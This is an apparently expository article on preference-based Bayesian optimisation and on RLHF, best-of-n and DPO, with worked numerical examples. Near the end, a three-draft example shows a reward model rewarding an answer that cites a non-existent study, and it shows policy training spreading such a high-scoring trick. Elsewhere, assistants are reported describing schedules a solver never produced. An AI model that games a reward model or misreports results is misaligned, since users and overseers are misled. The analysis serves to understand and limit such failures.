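Expected improvement favours the two outsiders, because the favourite cannot improve on itself. That makes sense when the program measures each design's quality directly. With comparisons, the engineer's answer shows only which outsider is better, and the expected utility of the one she prefers is 1.05, barely above the favourite's. To find out whether an outsider beats the favourite, the program has to show her the favourite again.

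Astudillo and colleagues prove that with expected improvement, the gap between the chosen design and the best one may never shrink to zero, however many questions people answer. They also prove that the gap does shrink to zero with EUBO under certain conditions, including a finite set of designs. Expected improvement is most likely to fail in this way when a good, well-understood design already exists, as when a carmaker updates its current model. When the researchers simulated such a case with seven settings, expected improvement stalled and EUBO kept making progress.

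EUBO was compared with five other rules on six test problems, with 150 questions after a random start. It did best on five of the six, the exception being a car cab design problem. EUBO took between 7 and 12 seconds to choose each question. The program can hide some of that delay by working out the next question for each possible answer while the person is deciding.

### More than two options

Astudillo and colleagues extended EUBO to any number of options, as **qEUBO**, where *q* is how many the engineer sees at once. It is the expected utility of the best option in the whole set:

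qEUBO = E[max(*g(y₁)*, …, *g(y_q)*)]

Adding the second outsider to the favourite and the first outsider raises the value from 1.16 to 1.29. The average has no simple formula for more than two options, so the program estimates it by drawing many random samples from the model.

In their tests, asking users to pick the best of four car designs took fewer questions than asking them to compare two. Each answer contains more information, since choosing one design out of four settles three comparisons. Going from four to six brought a smaller and less consistent gain, and an earlier study had found little benefit from larger sets. The users in these tests were simulated and chose from four as easily as from two, but a person would need longer.

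### The exact knowledge gradient

EUBO is a shortcut that is exact only for error-free answers. The quantity it stands in for is called the **knowledge gradient**: how much a question is expected to improve the final recommendation, allowing for errors. For a pair, the program would need to calculate

P(*y₁* wins) × (best expected utility if *y₁* wins) + P(*y₂* wins) × (best expected utility if *y₂* wins)

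and subtract the best expected utility before the question. Researchers had considered this impractical, because utilities no longer have a normal distribution after a comparison. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, showed in January 2026 that the new averages still have an exact formula. If *y₁* wins, the expected utility of any design *x* changes by

[φ(*t*) / Φ(*t*)] × Cov(*g(x)*, *g(y₁)* − *g(y₂)*) / √(*s*² + 1)

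where *t* is the expected gap divided by √(*s*² + 1), and the utilities are scaled so that judgement errors add a variance of 1 to the gap. The first factor is larger when the result is more surprising. The covariance measures how closely *x*'s utility is tied to the gap between the two options.

On this scale, the engineer is quite unreliable. She picks the better of two designs that are 0.4 apart only 66% of the time. Her answer about the favourite and the outsider would have these effects:

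- **She picks the outsider (38% chance).** Its expected utility rises from 0.6 to 1.10, and the program recommends it.
- **She picks the favourite (62% chance).** The program still recommends the favourite, with an expected utility of just over 1.00.

The average is 1.04, so the question is worth 0.04, compared with 0.16 if she made no errors. The question about the runner-up is now worth nothing, because the program recommends the favourite whichever answer she gives. Even if the runner-up wins, its expected utility rises only from 0.90 to 0.91, while the favourite's falls to 0.99. EUBO still gives this question a value of 0.02.

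Wu and Gardner tested the exact knowledge gradient on six functions with two to seven settings, asking 100 questions after a random start. It beat every other rule on five of the six when about 10% of comparisons among the very best designs were wrong, and it also did well when 30% were wrong. Ordinary expected improvement was competitive with EUBO and the knowledge gradient, so the stalling that Astudillo and colleagues describe does not always appear within a realistic number of questions.

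The exact version did slightly worse than EUBO on a two-dimensional test function with error-free answers. After 50 questions, its recommendation was 0.0191 below the best possible value, compared with 0.0182 for EUBO. Wu and Gardner explain that their method assumed a fixed level of error when there was none, so it avoided comparing similar designs because it expected unreliable answers. EUBO asked about pairs very close to the estimated best, and those answers were useful because they were always right.

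*Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) reports a similar pattern for another variant of EUBO that allows for errors. The variant usually beat the original when answers were noisy, but not when they were error-free. Engineers make errors, and sometimes see no difference between two cars. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) estimates the smallest gap in utility that the person can notice.

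### When there are dozens of settings

The front of the car has five settings, but some problems have a hundred. Searching the whole space for each question is then inefficient, because nearly all of it is unexplored and therefore uncertain. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) keeps the search close to the best design so far. In its most reliable version, the program chooses questions only from a limited region around that design. The region grows after several new designs in a row beat the current best, and shrinks after several in a row fail to.

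This version found the best final settings for two simulated walking robots, one with 33 settings and one with 102. For the robot with 102 settings, it started from the best of 510 random trials and ran for 1,020 rounds. A person taking ten seconds per comparison would need nearly three hours to complete those rounds, and the researchers have not yet tested the method with human judges. Local search was less reliable without a good starting point, and some versions got trapped near poor designs. In smoother problems with fewer settings, searching the whole space remained competitive.

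### Separating outcomes from preferences

In the basic loop, the engineer has to wait for crash simulations before answering each question. If every question compares two new cars, 75 questions require 150 simulations. Comparing one new car with the best so far still requires about 75. Lin and colleagues avoid this wait by using two models. One predicts the outcomes *f(x)* of a design from the thicknesses of its parts, and the other predicts the utility *g* of a set of outcomes. The engineer compares sets of outcomes, which can be hypothetical, and so can answer a question without waiting for a simulation.

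On the car problem, their procedure was as follows:

1. The simulator runs 16 designs spread across the design space, and a Gaussian process learns how the five thicknesses affect mass, deceleration and intrusion.
2. The program draws one plausible version of the relationship between thicknesses and outcomes from that model. It considers only outcomes that some car could achieve if this version were true.
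3. It picks the pair of outcomes with the highest EUBO and asks the decision-maker to choose. It then repeats steps 2 and 3 with a new draw each time, for 25 questions.
4. It picks eight new designs to simulate, using a form of expected improvement that allows for uncertainty in both models.
5. It updates both models and returns to step 2, for three rounds in total.

The whole process takes 75 comparisons and 40 simulations. Lin and colleagues estimate from their pilot studies that the comparisons would take a person about 15 minutes.

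The program learns more from each answer when it uses two models, one predicting outcomes from thicknesses and the other predicting utility from outcomes. Suppose the engineer prefers a car that is 50 kg heavier but has 1 cm less intrusion. With a single model linking thicknesses to utility, the program would learn mainly about cars with similar thicknesses. With two models, it learns about a trade-off that applies to any car with similar outcomes, whatever the thicknesses of its parts. Each simulation also supplies three measurements for the outcome model, even if the engineer never sees that car. If she clearly dislikes heavy cars, the program can avoid simulating thicknesses that it expects to produce them.

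To compare the quality of the final designs, Lin and colleagues gave a single-model method the same number of simulations as the two-model method. Its questions compared pairs of designs that the simulator had already run. The two-model method found better designs on all four main test problems, including car design. The decision-makers were simulated and chose the worse option 10% of the time.

The limit on which outcomes step 2 can ask about also matters. A very light car with almost no intrusion would score highly on nearly any utility model, but if no such car can exist, asking about it wastes a question. When Lin and colleagues let EUBO choose from a wide box of outcomes, it spent too many questions on impossible cars. Asking only about results already simulated is also wasteful. The 2025 paper on monotonic neural networks found that EUBO did better when it could ask about other outcomes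 too.

The two-model method, like a weighted sum, misses unmeasured qualities that the engineer cares about, such as the shape of the bonnet. Hypothetical outcomes also have to make sense to the person judging them. An engineer can compare two rows of crash figures, but someone choosing between two animations of a fire needs to see the animations.

### Choosing from a pool and calling a solver

Other problems, called combinatorial problems, involve combining parts under strict rules, such as choosing compatible components for a computer or planning a delivery route. There are too many possible solutions to list, and a small change can make a valid one invalid. Specialised programs called solvers can find the best valid solution once they have a formula for utility, so the task is to learn that formula.

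Earlier methods also used the solver to create each question, running it twice to get two solutions. For routes with 20 stops, this took 52 seconds per question, and with 100 stops it ran past the five-minute limit. Defresne and colleagues prepare a pool of 10,000 random solutions in advance and choose questions from that, which takes at most a twentieth of a second. Their method has five steps:

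1. **Build the pool.** The solutions can break some of the rules, provided a person can still judge them. For example, a route may collect too little in total, but it cannot be in disconnected pieces.
2. **Group similar solutions.** The program sorts the pool into clusters by properties such as distance and fuel use.
3. **Choose a question.** It picks two clusters at random and takes the solution with the highest score from each. The score is (1 − *w*) × expected utility + *w* × uncertainty.
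4. **Refit.** After each answer, it refits the 25 sets of weights that it uses to measure uncertainty.
5. **Solve.** After the last question, it averages the weights and runs the solver once to find the best valid solution.

The weight *w* is 1 for the first question, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. If the favourite and the outsider from the car example were in the same cluster, the outsider would score higher for the first two questions and the favourite from the third onwards.

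On routes with 10 stops, the method needed 20 questions on average to get within 10% of the best possible utility, compared with 66 for an earlier method. After 100 questions, its regret was 0.5%, compared with 2.7% for the earlier method. Allowing the pool to include solutions that break the rules increased regret only slightly. On the computer problem, regret was 2.2% with such a pool and 1.9% with a pool of only valid solutions, which took about 30 times as long to prepare.

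Clustering made a much bigger difference. Without it, 98% of the pairs in the routing test were similar enough to fall in the same cluster, regret rose from 0.5% to 13.5%, and the share of satisfied users fell from 100% to 40%. The score in step 3 rates each solution separately, so it does not account for how similar two high-scoring routes are. EUBO would, because it scores the pair together, and Defresne and colleagues suggest that a rule for whole pairs could make their method more efficient.

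## How well does expert-guided search work on real problems?

Most of the results so far came from simulated experts. Researchers who write the utility function themselves know how good every design is, so they can calculate regret exactly. With a real engineer, nobody knows how far the chosen car falls short of the best one, so studies of real experts need other measures. Some check whether the search finds answers already known to be good, such as approved drugs. Others ask people how much they like the result, although an engineer may be happy with a car only because she never saw a better one.

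### Written remarks instead of comparisons

LILO fits its Gaussian process to pairwise labels that a language model derives from the expert's remarks. Kobalczyk and colleagues tested it on ten problems, each combining a simulator with a utility function. Three used an artificial function with eight settings and four outcomes. Two simulated the front of a car, and one simulated a side-impact crash with eleven outcomes to trade off. Two involved adjusting a room's climate, one for an office worker and one for a summer athlete. The other two involved choosing the layout of a neural network, one for someone who needs it small and fast and one for a researcher who mainly wants accuracy.

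Each run lasted eight rounds, and the researchers repeated it 32 times. In every round, the program tested as many new designs as the problem had settings (five for the front of the car) and then put two questions to the expert. The researchers compared LILO with four other methods:

- **Comparisons.** The expert compares two pairs of results per round and never makes a mistake.
- **Exact utilities.** The program receives the true utility of two results per round, which no real expert could supply.
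- **Language model alone.** A language model reads the expert's remarks and the results so far, and proposes the next designs itself.
- **Language model with estimates.** The language model still proposes the designs, but it also receives utilities estimated in the same way as LILO's.

LILO found better designs than all four, especially in the early rounds. With one remark per round, it could match or beat a search that received 8 to 16 comparisons per round, again mostly near the start.

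The two methods in which a language model proposed the designs often started well when the outcomes had a familiar meaning, such as floor temperature, but then barely improved. The version with estimates differs from LILO only in how it picks the next designs, so LILO's continued progress must come largely from its acquisition function.

The searches that used numbers and comparisons kept improving, and when the researchers extended the runs to 16 rounds, they caught up with LILO and sometimes overtook it. The results on the artificial function show how much the methods' relative performance depends on what the expert wants. The table gives the best utility found so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over 30 runs.

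| What the expert wants | Round | LILO | Comparisons | Exact utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes close to a target point | 2 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| | 8 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Outcomes above set thresholds | 2 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| | 8 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| High values on every outcome | 2 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| | 8 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

LILO keeps a large lead only when the expert has a target point in mind. One likely reason is that the researchers wrote the expert's opening message, which states the target value for every outcome in this problem and lists the thresholds in the threshold problem. The searches based on comparisons and exact utilities had to infer these values from a few answers. An engineer who could state her ideal mass, deceleration and intrusion this precisely would need preference learning much less.

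The messages in the room problems are closer to how people talk. The occupant at first says only that they want to be comfortable, and later mentions stale air or a floor that feels too cold. Kobalczyk and colleagues report a consistent early lead across the ten problems, including these, so precise opening messages are unlikely to explain all of it.

The main weakness of the evidence is that a language model also played the expert. It was given a description of the utility function and the true utility of every design tested so far, and told not to reveal the formula. A real engineer would not have those values and might forget her earlier remarks. In the main experiments, the same model, Llama 3.3, both wrote the remarks and interpreted them. Results were similar when either of two other models interpreted them, so LILO does not depend on using the same model for both roles. But a language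 model may still write clearer feedback than a busy engineer would, and Kobalczyk and colleagues suggest studies with human decision-makers as a next step.

In their other experiments, pairwise labels led the search to better designs than numerical scores did. The model fitted to pairwise labels was also better at picking the best design already tested, which matters when there are too many for a person to look through. In the main experiments, the language model labelled 64 pairs per round. When it could label only a few, choosing them with qEUBO worked better than choosing at random.

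An expert's background knowledge also helped. A language model given short notes on the problem chose better first designs than random sampling did. For the car, the note explained what the settings and outcomes were.

LILO can also handle outcomes that are hard to express as numbers. In one test, it adjusted four settings, such as maximum length, of a program that summarises news articles. The simulated expert commented on the summaries themselves in each of five rounds. On 20 unseen articles, LILO's settings did as well as those from searches that received either every possible comparison or the exact utilities in each round.

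### Conversations about school start times

A language model can take over more of the process by interviewing the decision-maker and setting up the optimisation problem itself. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) tested such assistants on a scheduling problem from San Francisco's school district. The assistant turns the decision-maker's answers into constraints and weights, and a solver finds the best schedule under them. Unlike LILO, the assistant fits no preference model, so it has no measure of its uncertainty about what the person wants.

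An earlier attempt to optimise school start times in Boston failed because the people affected felt excluded. In San Francisco, researchers instead gave principals, parents and administrators interactive spreadsheets to explore the options. Drossman and colleagues used a simplified version of the problem with ten schools and three start times, which gives 59,049 possible schedules. Each decision-maker cares about three things: when one particular school starts, how many students start at the same time (which affects the cost of buses), and how much the schedule changes for everyone.

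Language models again played the decision-makers. The researchers wrote 109 utility functions and paired each with every combination of speaking style (vague or precise) and information about how good a proposal was (brief or detailed), which gave 436 simulated people. Each talked to eight assistants, for a total of 3,488 conversations.

The best assistant found a schedule with the highest possible utility in 65% of conversations. When the decision-maker could send only one message, it succeeded 17% of the time. Telling the decision-maker to share everything relevant in that message raised the rate only to 26%. People often discover a concern only when they see a proposal. For example, a principal may ask for a later start and then object to the crowding it causes.

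The design of the assistant made a large difference as well:

| Assistant | Ideal schedule found | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot that writes its own code | 31% | 8.8 |
| Also has a description of the problem | 50% | 6.3 |
| Also receives schedules in readable form | 55% | 6.1 |
| Uses four fixed tools instead of writing code | 65% | 6.5 |

The general chatbot often tried schedules one at a time without a solver, which is feasible with ten schools but would not be with hundreds. Assistants that received the solver's raw output sometimes misread it and described a schedule the solver had not produced, so the decision-maker then commented on the wrong schedule.

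Errors in the code were harder to notice. In one conversation, the assistant offered to see what would happen if some schools had no start time. The simulated principal agreed, and the assistant rewrote the problem so that the schedule could omit one school. The fixed tools made this impossible because they only let the assistant set or forbid a school's start time, change the weights on the two district-wide goals, put a limit on either goal, or remove an earlier constraint. When the principal asked the tool-using assistant for a 9:30 start and less disruption elsewhere, it replied that it could not bring the average change below 16 minutes and offered three options.

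The tool-using assistant's lead over the general chatbot was smallest with GPT-5, the newest language model in the study. The chatbot's success rate was 11% with GPT-3.5, 31% with GPT-4.1 and 45% with GPT-5, while the assistant's was 34%, 65% and 63%. The advantage of fixed tools may therefore be smaller today on a problem of this size.

All these success rates probably overstate what a real principal could expect. The simulated principals could check whether a schedule had reached their highest possible utility, and 284 of the 436 conversations with the best assistant ended because it had. Real principals have no such signal, so they might accept the third-best schedule, or see the best one and keep asking for changes. Even the vague speakers in the simulation were told whether a schedule was ideal, and their success rate was 44%, compared with 76% for precise speakers, who also learned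 what was wrong with it.

Drossman and colleagues chose simulation because a study with people would be slow and expensive, and because nobody could bring the same people back to test the next assistant. The simulated conversations cost about $800 in total. Simulated users are common in this field for similar reasons. In *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used synthetic preferences to test a search for decision rules that people can read and check. Their program first removes every option that another option beats on all counts, since choosing the obvious winner gives no information about a person's trade-offs.

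### A chemist and 100,000 molecules

Drug discovery offers a test with a real expert. In virtual screening, a docking program estimates how strongly each molecule in a large digital library binds to a target protein. Chemists then choose among the top scorers by weighing other properties, such as toxicity. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) introduces CheapVS, a system that learns these trade-offs during the search so that it uses less computing time on molecules a chemist would reject.

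They tried it on two proteins: EGFR, a target for cancer drugs, and DRD2, a dopamine receptor in the brain. The library held 100,000 molecules, including 37 drugs known to act on EGFR and 58 known to act on DRD2. All of these drugs were either approved or in late-stage trials. The search worked as follows:

1. The program picks 1,000 molecules at random and runs the docking program on them.
2. The chemist compares 200 pairs, looking at each molecule's structure and properties. For EGFR, the properties are binding strength, weight, how readily the molecule dissolves in fat, and how long it lasts in the body. For DRD2, they include the predicted risk of liver damage and the ability to reach the brain.
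3. One Gaussian process learns to predict binding strength from a molecule's structure, and another learns the chemist's utility from the properties.
4. The program uses both models to choose the next 500 molecules, and the search returns to step 2. It does this ten times.

After docking 6% of the library, CheapVS had found 16 of the 37 EGFR drugs and 37 of the 58 DRD2 drugs (Dang and colleagues give the DRD2 figure as 36 of 57 in their conclusion). A random 6% would contain about two of the EGFR drugs and three or four of the DRD2 drugs. The best search that considered only binding strength found 22% of the EGFR drugs, about half as many as CheapVS. After docking about 1,200 molecules, CheapVS had found over 60% of the DRD2 drugs, while the best binding-only search had found none.

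These results are based on very little human data. One chemist made the 2,200 comparisons in about ten hours, or roughly 16 seconds each, slightly slower than the staff at Meta. The researchers ran the EGFR search from two random starting points and the DRD2 search from one, so luck may account for some of the difference between methods.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the chemist's judgement. The binding-only search ignored every other property, so CheapVS had both more information and a person to weigh it. A fairer test would compare CheapVS with a program that used the same properties with fixed weights or standard cut-offs from chemistry textbooks. Dang and colleagues had also checked that known drugs differed from other molecules on the chosen properties, and that difference makes the properties more useful for finding known drugs.

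The comparisons show that the chemist had consistent preferences that the program could learn. The researchers trained the utility model on 80% of the 1,200 real comparisons, and it correctly predicted about 80% of the choices in the rest. A linear model that treated each property separately predicted 61%, and adding interactions between properties raised this to 74%. This suggests that the chemist did not trade one property for another at a constant rate. For example, the fitted model for DRD2 scored medium-sized molecules highest, whereas a weighted sum can only give higher scores to heavier molecules or to lighter ones.

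Dang and colleagues ran separate tests with artificial utility functions, for which they could calculate regret. The utility model correctly predicted 66% to 96% of held-out choices, depending on the function. In searches of a smaller library of 20,000 molecules, repeated five times, regret fell under every selection rule they tried, and much faster under the more advanced rules than under random choice. These tests show that the search works when the program can learn the utility function. They provide little evidence about chemistry, because the functions were standard mathematical test surfaces.

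Learning the chemist's preferences also did not make up for poor measurements. CheapVS found about 43% of the EGFR drugs when it used Vina, an established docking program, but only about 30% with the researchers' own neural network and 10% with a larger one called Chai-1. The last figure is well below the 22% that a search could reach using binding strength alone.

This is partly why Dang and colleagues warn against greedily picking the molecule with the highest predicted utility. The prediction combines two estimates, one of binding strength and one of what the chemist wants, and errors in the first carry over into the second. Suppose a molecule is worth pursuing only if its binding strength is above 9.0. The model predicts 9.5 for molecule A, with a standard deviation of 1.0, and 9.3 for molecule B, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Ranking by predicted strength alone would put A first,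 but A has only a 69% chance of passing the threshold, compared with 93% for B.

CheapVS allows for this by averaging a molecule's score over many plausible values of its binding strength. Otherwise, its selection rule in the main experiments was close to greedy: it normally picked the molecules with the best scores and chose at random about 5% of the time. So most of the caution came from the averaging, along with new measurements and answers from the chemist in every round.

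Finding known drugs is a demanding test because nobody designed the answers to suit the method. But promising molecules that nobody has developed yet don't count as successes, and the test favours searches for molecules that resemble existing drugs. Discovering a new drug would also require laboratory tests, which this study did not include.

### Tests with larger groups of people

Studies with many participants usually involve matters of taste, because anyone can judge them. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes a method that adapts a generative model's output to one person after a few comparisons. The researchers recruited 960 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks, and did not tell them which method they were using. Half of the participants played a described persona, and the others followed their own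 preferences, which vary more and are harder to learn. The improvements seen with simulated users also appeared with real ones.

That is some reassurance about the simulated studies, at least for comparing methods. But the sessions averaged only seven and a half minutes and covered food and visual preferences. People had little time to get tired or change their minds, and they did not have to weigh unfamiliar trade-offs as a principal or an engineer would.

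Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, considered the case where a person has an image in mind but can no longer get closer to it by rewording the prompt. In each round, their program shows several variations of the current image, and the user picks one or more closest to the target. A Gaussian process learns from the choices and adjusts a small number of parameters inside the image generator. The researchers typically allow about 50 questions.

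In the experiments, a person chose a target image, and the program started from a similar one. Thirty outside volunteers then judged which method's final image was closest to the target. The new method did better than five others, some of which relied on reward models trained in advance on other people's preferences. The volunteers' judgments are stronger evidence than the users' own satisfaction scores would be, because users might like an image more after working on it for 50 rounds. However, a fixed target makes the task easier than most design problems, since an engineer, for example, has no picture of the ideal car to compare with. Brochu and colleagues' users were also matching a target.

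Studies with real users can also show which kinds of question suit people best. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, had 360 people judge text summaries and colour-corrected images. Each person used one of six methods, which included rating a single item, choosing between two, and ranking several. They recommend letting people rank several options and indicate how far apart they are. This gives the program more information per question than a plain choice, and seeing the options side by side makes it easier to rate them consistently.

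More informative questions can be harder to answer. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people who used reinforcement learning in their daily work compared simulated behaviours in pairs and in groups. They used each tool for seven three-minute rounds and rated the pairwise tool as easier to use. Ten people are too few to settle which approach is better.

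Ou and colleagues included two buttons that have no equivalent in most simulated studies, "I don't know" and "I'm satisfied". The "I don't know" button matters because preferential methods usually assume that a person always has a preference, even a weak one. The "I'm satisfied" button lets people end the search themselves, without needing to know whether a better option exists. They also point out that people may change their goal partway through, while the program still fits a single utility function to all their answers.

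## How does direct optimisation against a reward model work?

Direct optimisation relies on the reward model to score practice that nobody watches. A robot that learns by trial and error may need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to review in full. In a guided search, by contrast, an engineer can look at every batch of designs.

### Backflips from 900 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues tested this on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not tell. Meanwhile, the researchers kept training the policy to earn more predicted reward and updating the reward model with the latest answers. A clip's score was the sum of the rewards the model gave to each moment in it. The Bradley–Terry formula converted the difference between two scores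 into the probability that a person would prefer one clip to the other. The researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

On eight robotics tasks, about 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. The seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons and gave mixed results. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips are hard to judge. In the driving game Enduro, training on human answers worked better than training on the game's own score with a similar algorithm. Random driving rarely overtakes another car, but people gave credit for getting closer to one.

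People took three to five seconds per comparison, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that the labour would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25. They also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, by making 900 comparisons themselves in under an hour.

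In another test, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never scored any, so the rallies went on endlessly. The reward model had seen only early play and learned only part of the true reward. The answers to the comparisons in this test came from the game's real score, so human error played no role.

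### From robots to language models

Before the comparisons, developers of language models usually train the model to imitate good example answers. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning, and the resulting model becomes the reference policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used this stage, followed by reward modelling and reinforcement learning, to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually repeat the stages, updating the comparisons and the reward model as they go.

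### The objective and its solution

Let π(*y*) be the probability that the policy gives answer *y* to a particular prompt, π_ref(*y*) the probability under the reference policy, and *r(y)* the learned score. Training tries to maximise

expected *r(y)* − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where β is the price, in points of score, of each nat of drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for charging this price. It keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

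The best policy under this objective has an exact formula:

π*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) × e^(*r(y)*/β) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of π_ref(*y*) × e^(*r(y)*/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short:

1. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) over the policy's own answers. The objective is therefore the average of *r(y)* − β ln(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)).
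2. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives *r(y)* = β ln(π*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + β ln *Z*.
3. Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves β ln *Z* − β × KL(π, π*).
4. The policy has no effect on β ln *Z*. The KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

An answer's odds against another rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7, for every β points by which it outscores the other. An answer that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change these probabilities, so it does not matter here that comparisons do not fix the zero point. The scale does matter, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The scale depends on how often the judges made mistakes, so a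 β that keeps the policy close to the reference policy with one reward model may let it move far away with another.

### Three drafts

Suppose a language model is asked to summarise some research, and only three drafts are possible. The reference policy writes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, their weights are 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.5, 0.3 × e¹ = 0.82 and 0.2 × e³ = 4.02, so the third draft's probability is 4.02 / 5.33, or 75%.

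| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Average learned score | Drift in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.90 | 0 |
| β = 3 | 34% | 29% | 37% | 1.40 | 0.09 |
| β = 1 | 9% | 15% | 75% | 2.41 | 0.74 |

A policy that always wrote the third draft would score 3, but it would drift by 1.61 nats. At β = 1, its score after the penalty would be 1.39, compared with 1.67 for the mixture in the table.

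Suppose the third draft earned its high score by citing a study that does not exist. Its true quality is −1, while the other two scores are correct. The reference policy's average true quality is 0.10. Training lowers this average to −0.09 at β = 3 and to −0.60 at β = 1, although the learned score rises in both cases.

The penalty limits the damage, but it depends only on how far the policy moves, so it would be just as large if the third draft really were excellent. In that case, choosing β = 3 over β = 1 would lower true quality by a point. With these numbers, β = 1 gives the better result on average unless the third score has more than about a two-in-three chance of being wrong. If the draft were dangerous, with a true quality of −10, that threshold would fall to about one in five.

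### Training by policy gradient

Developers cannot calculate π* directly for a real language model, because *Z* is a sum over every possible answer. Zeng and colleagues give the vocabulary of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, as 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words). That allows more than 10^500 different answers of 100 tokens. Policy-gradient training approaches the solution by trial and error:

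1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the program subtracts that answer's share of the penalty, β ln(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)).
3. The program compares the result with a baseline, which is roughly what the policy earns on that prompt on average. The difference is the answer's **advantage**.
4. The program adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Larger advantages cause larger changes.
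5. The updated policy writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

In the three-draft example, the penalty is zero at first and the average score is 0.9, so the drafts have advantages of −0.9, 0.1 and 2.1. Training shifts probability towards the third draft, whose penalty grows as it becomes more common. At β = 1, once the policy reaches the probabilities in the table, every draft scores 1.67 after the penalty, so none has an advantage and the policy stops changing.

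Two common algorithms differ mainly in how they set the baseline. **Proximal policy optimisation** (PPO), which InstructGPT used, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the baseline, and also limits the size of each update. **Group relative policy optimisation** (GRPO) instead uses the average result for a group of answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't need to train a critic. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA language model, describes GRPO training with 128 prompts per step and 16 answers to each.

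An answer can influence training only if the policy generates it. In the earlier example, a high-scoring trick appears in one answer in a thousand. A group of 16 answers has only a 1.6% chance of including the trick, but a training step with 128 such groups will include about two cases. Training then makes the trick more common in later steps.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-*n* leaves the policy unchanged, samples *n* answers from it, and returns the one the reward model scores highest. In the three-draft example, it returns the third draft whenever at least one of the *n* samples is that draft. With six samples, the chance of this is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%, about the same as after training at β = 1. But best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores, so it would return the third draft just as often if that draft's score were 1.01 instead of 3.

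Researchers usually calculate the drift from a formula:

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The formula follows from ranking all possible answers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of *n* has rank *u* with density *n* × *u*^(*n*−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is ln *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of ln *u*. For the best of *n*, the average of ln *u* is −1/*n*, so the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 nats for 1,000.

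*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula gives an upper limit on the drift, although earlier work had treated it as exact. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, the real drift cannot exceed 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as *n* increases. In the three-draft example, choosing the best of 16 samples produces a drift of 1.47 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so unlikely that the *n* samples will almost never contain a repeat. That is usually true of long answers, but can be far from true of one-word replies.

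Beirami and colleagues also show that the chosen answer outscores a fresh answer from the reference policy at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time. This limit is 94% for 16 samples and 99.9% for 1,000, so most of the gain in win rate comes early. A win here means a higher score from the reward model, which a flawed answer can also get.

Best-of-*n* requires generating *n* answers to every prompt for as long as the system is in use. Developers can avoid this by training the policy to imitate the highest-scoring answers, as Meta did for Llama 2.

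### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, **direct preference optimisation** (DPO), starts from the rearranged solution in the proof above:

*r(y)* = β ln(π*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + β ln *Z*

The last term is impossible to compute in practice, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, so the term cancels:

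*r(a)* − *r(b)* = β ln(π*(*a*)/π_ref(*a*)) − β ln(π*(*b*)/π_ref(*b*))

The three drafts illustrate this. At β = 1, training raises the third draft's probability from 0.20 to 0.753, and the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.33. The first draft's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.094, which gives −1.67. The two logarithms differ by 3, as do the drafts' learned scores. Anyone who has both policies can therefore work out the differences between the scores.

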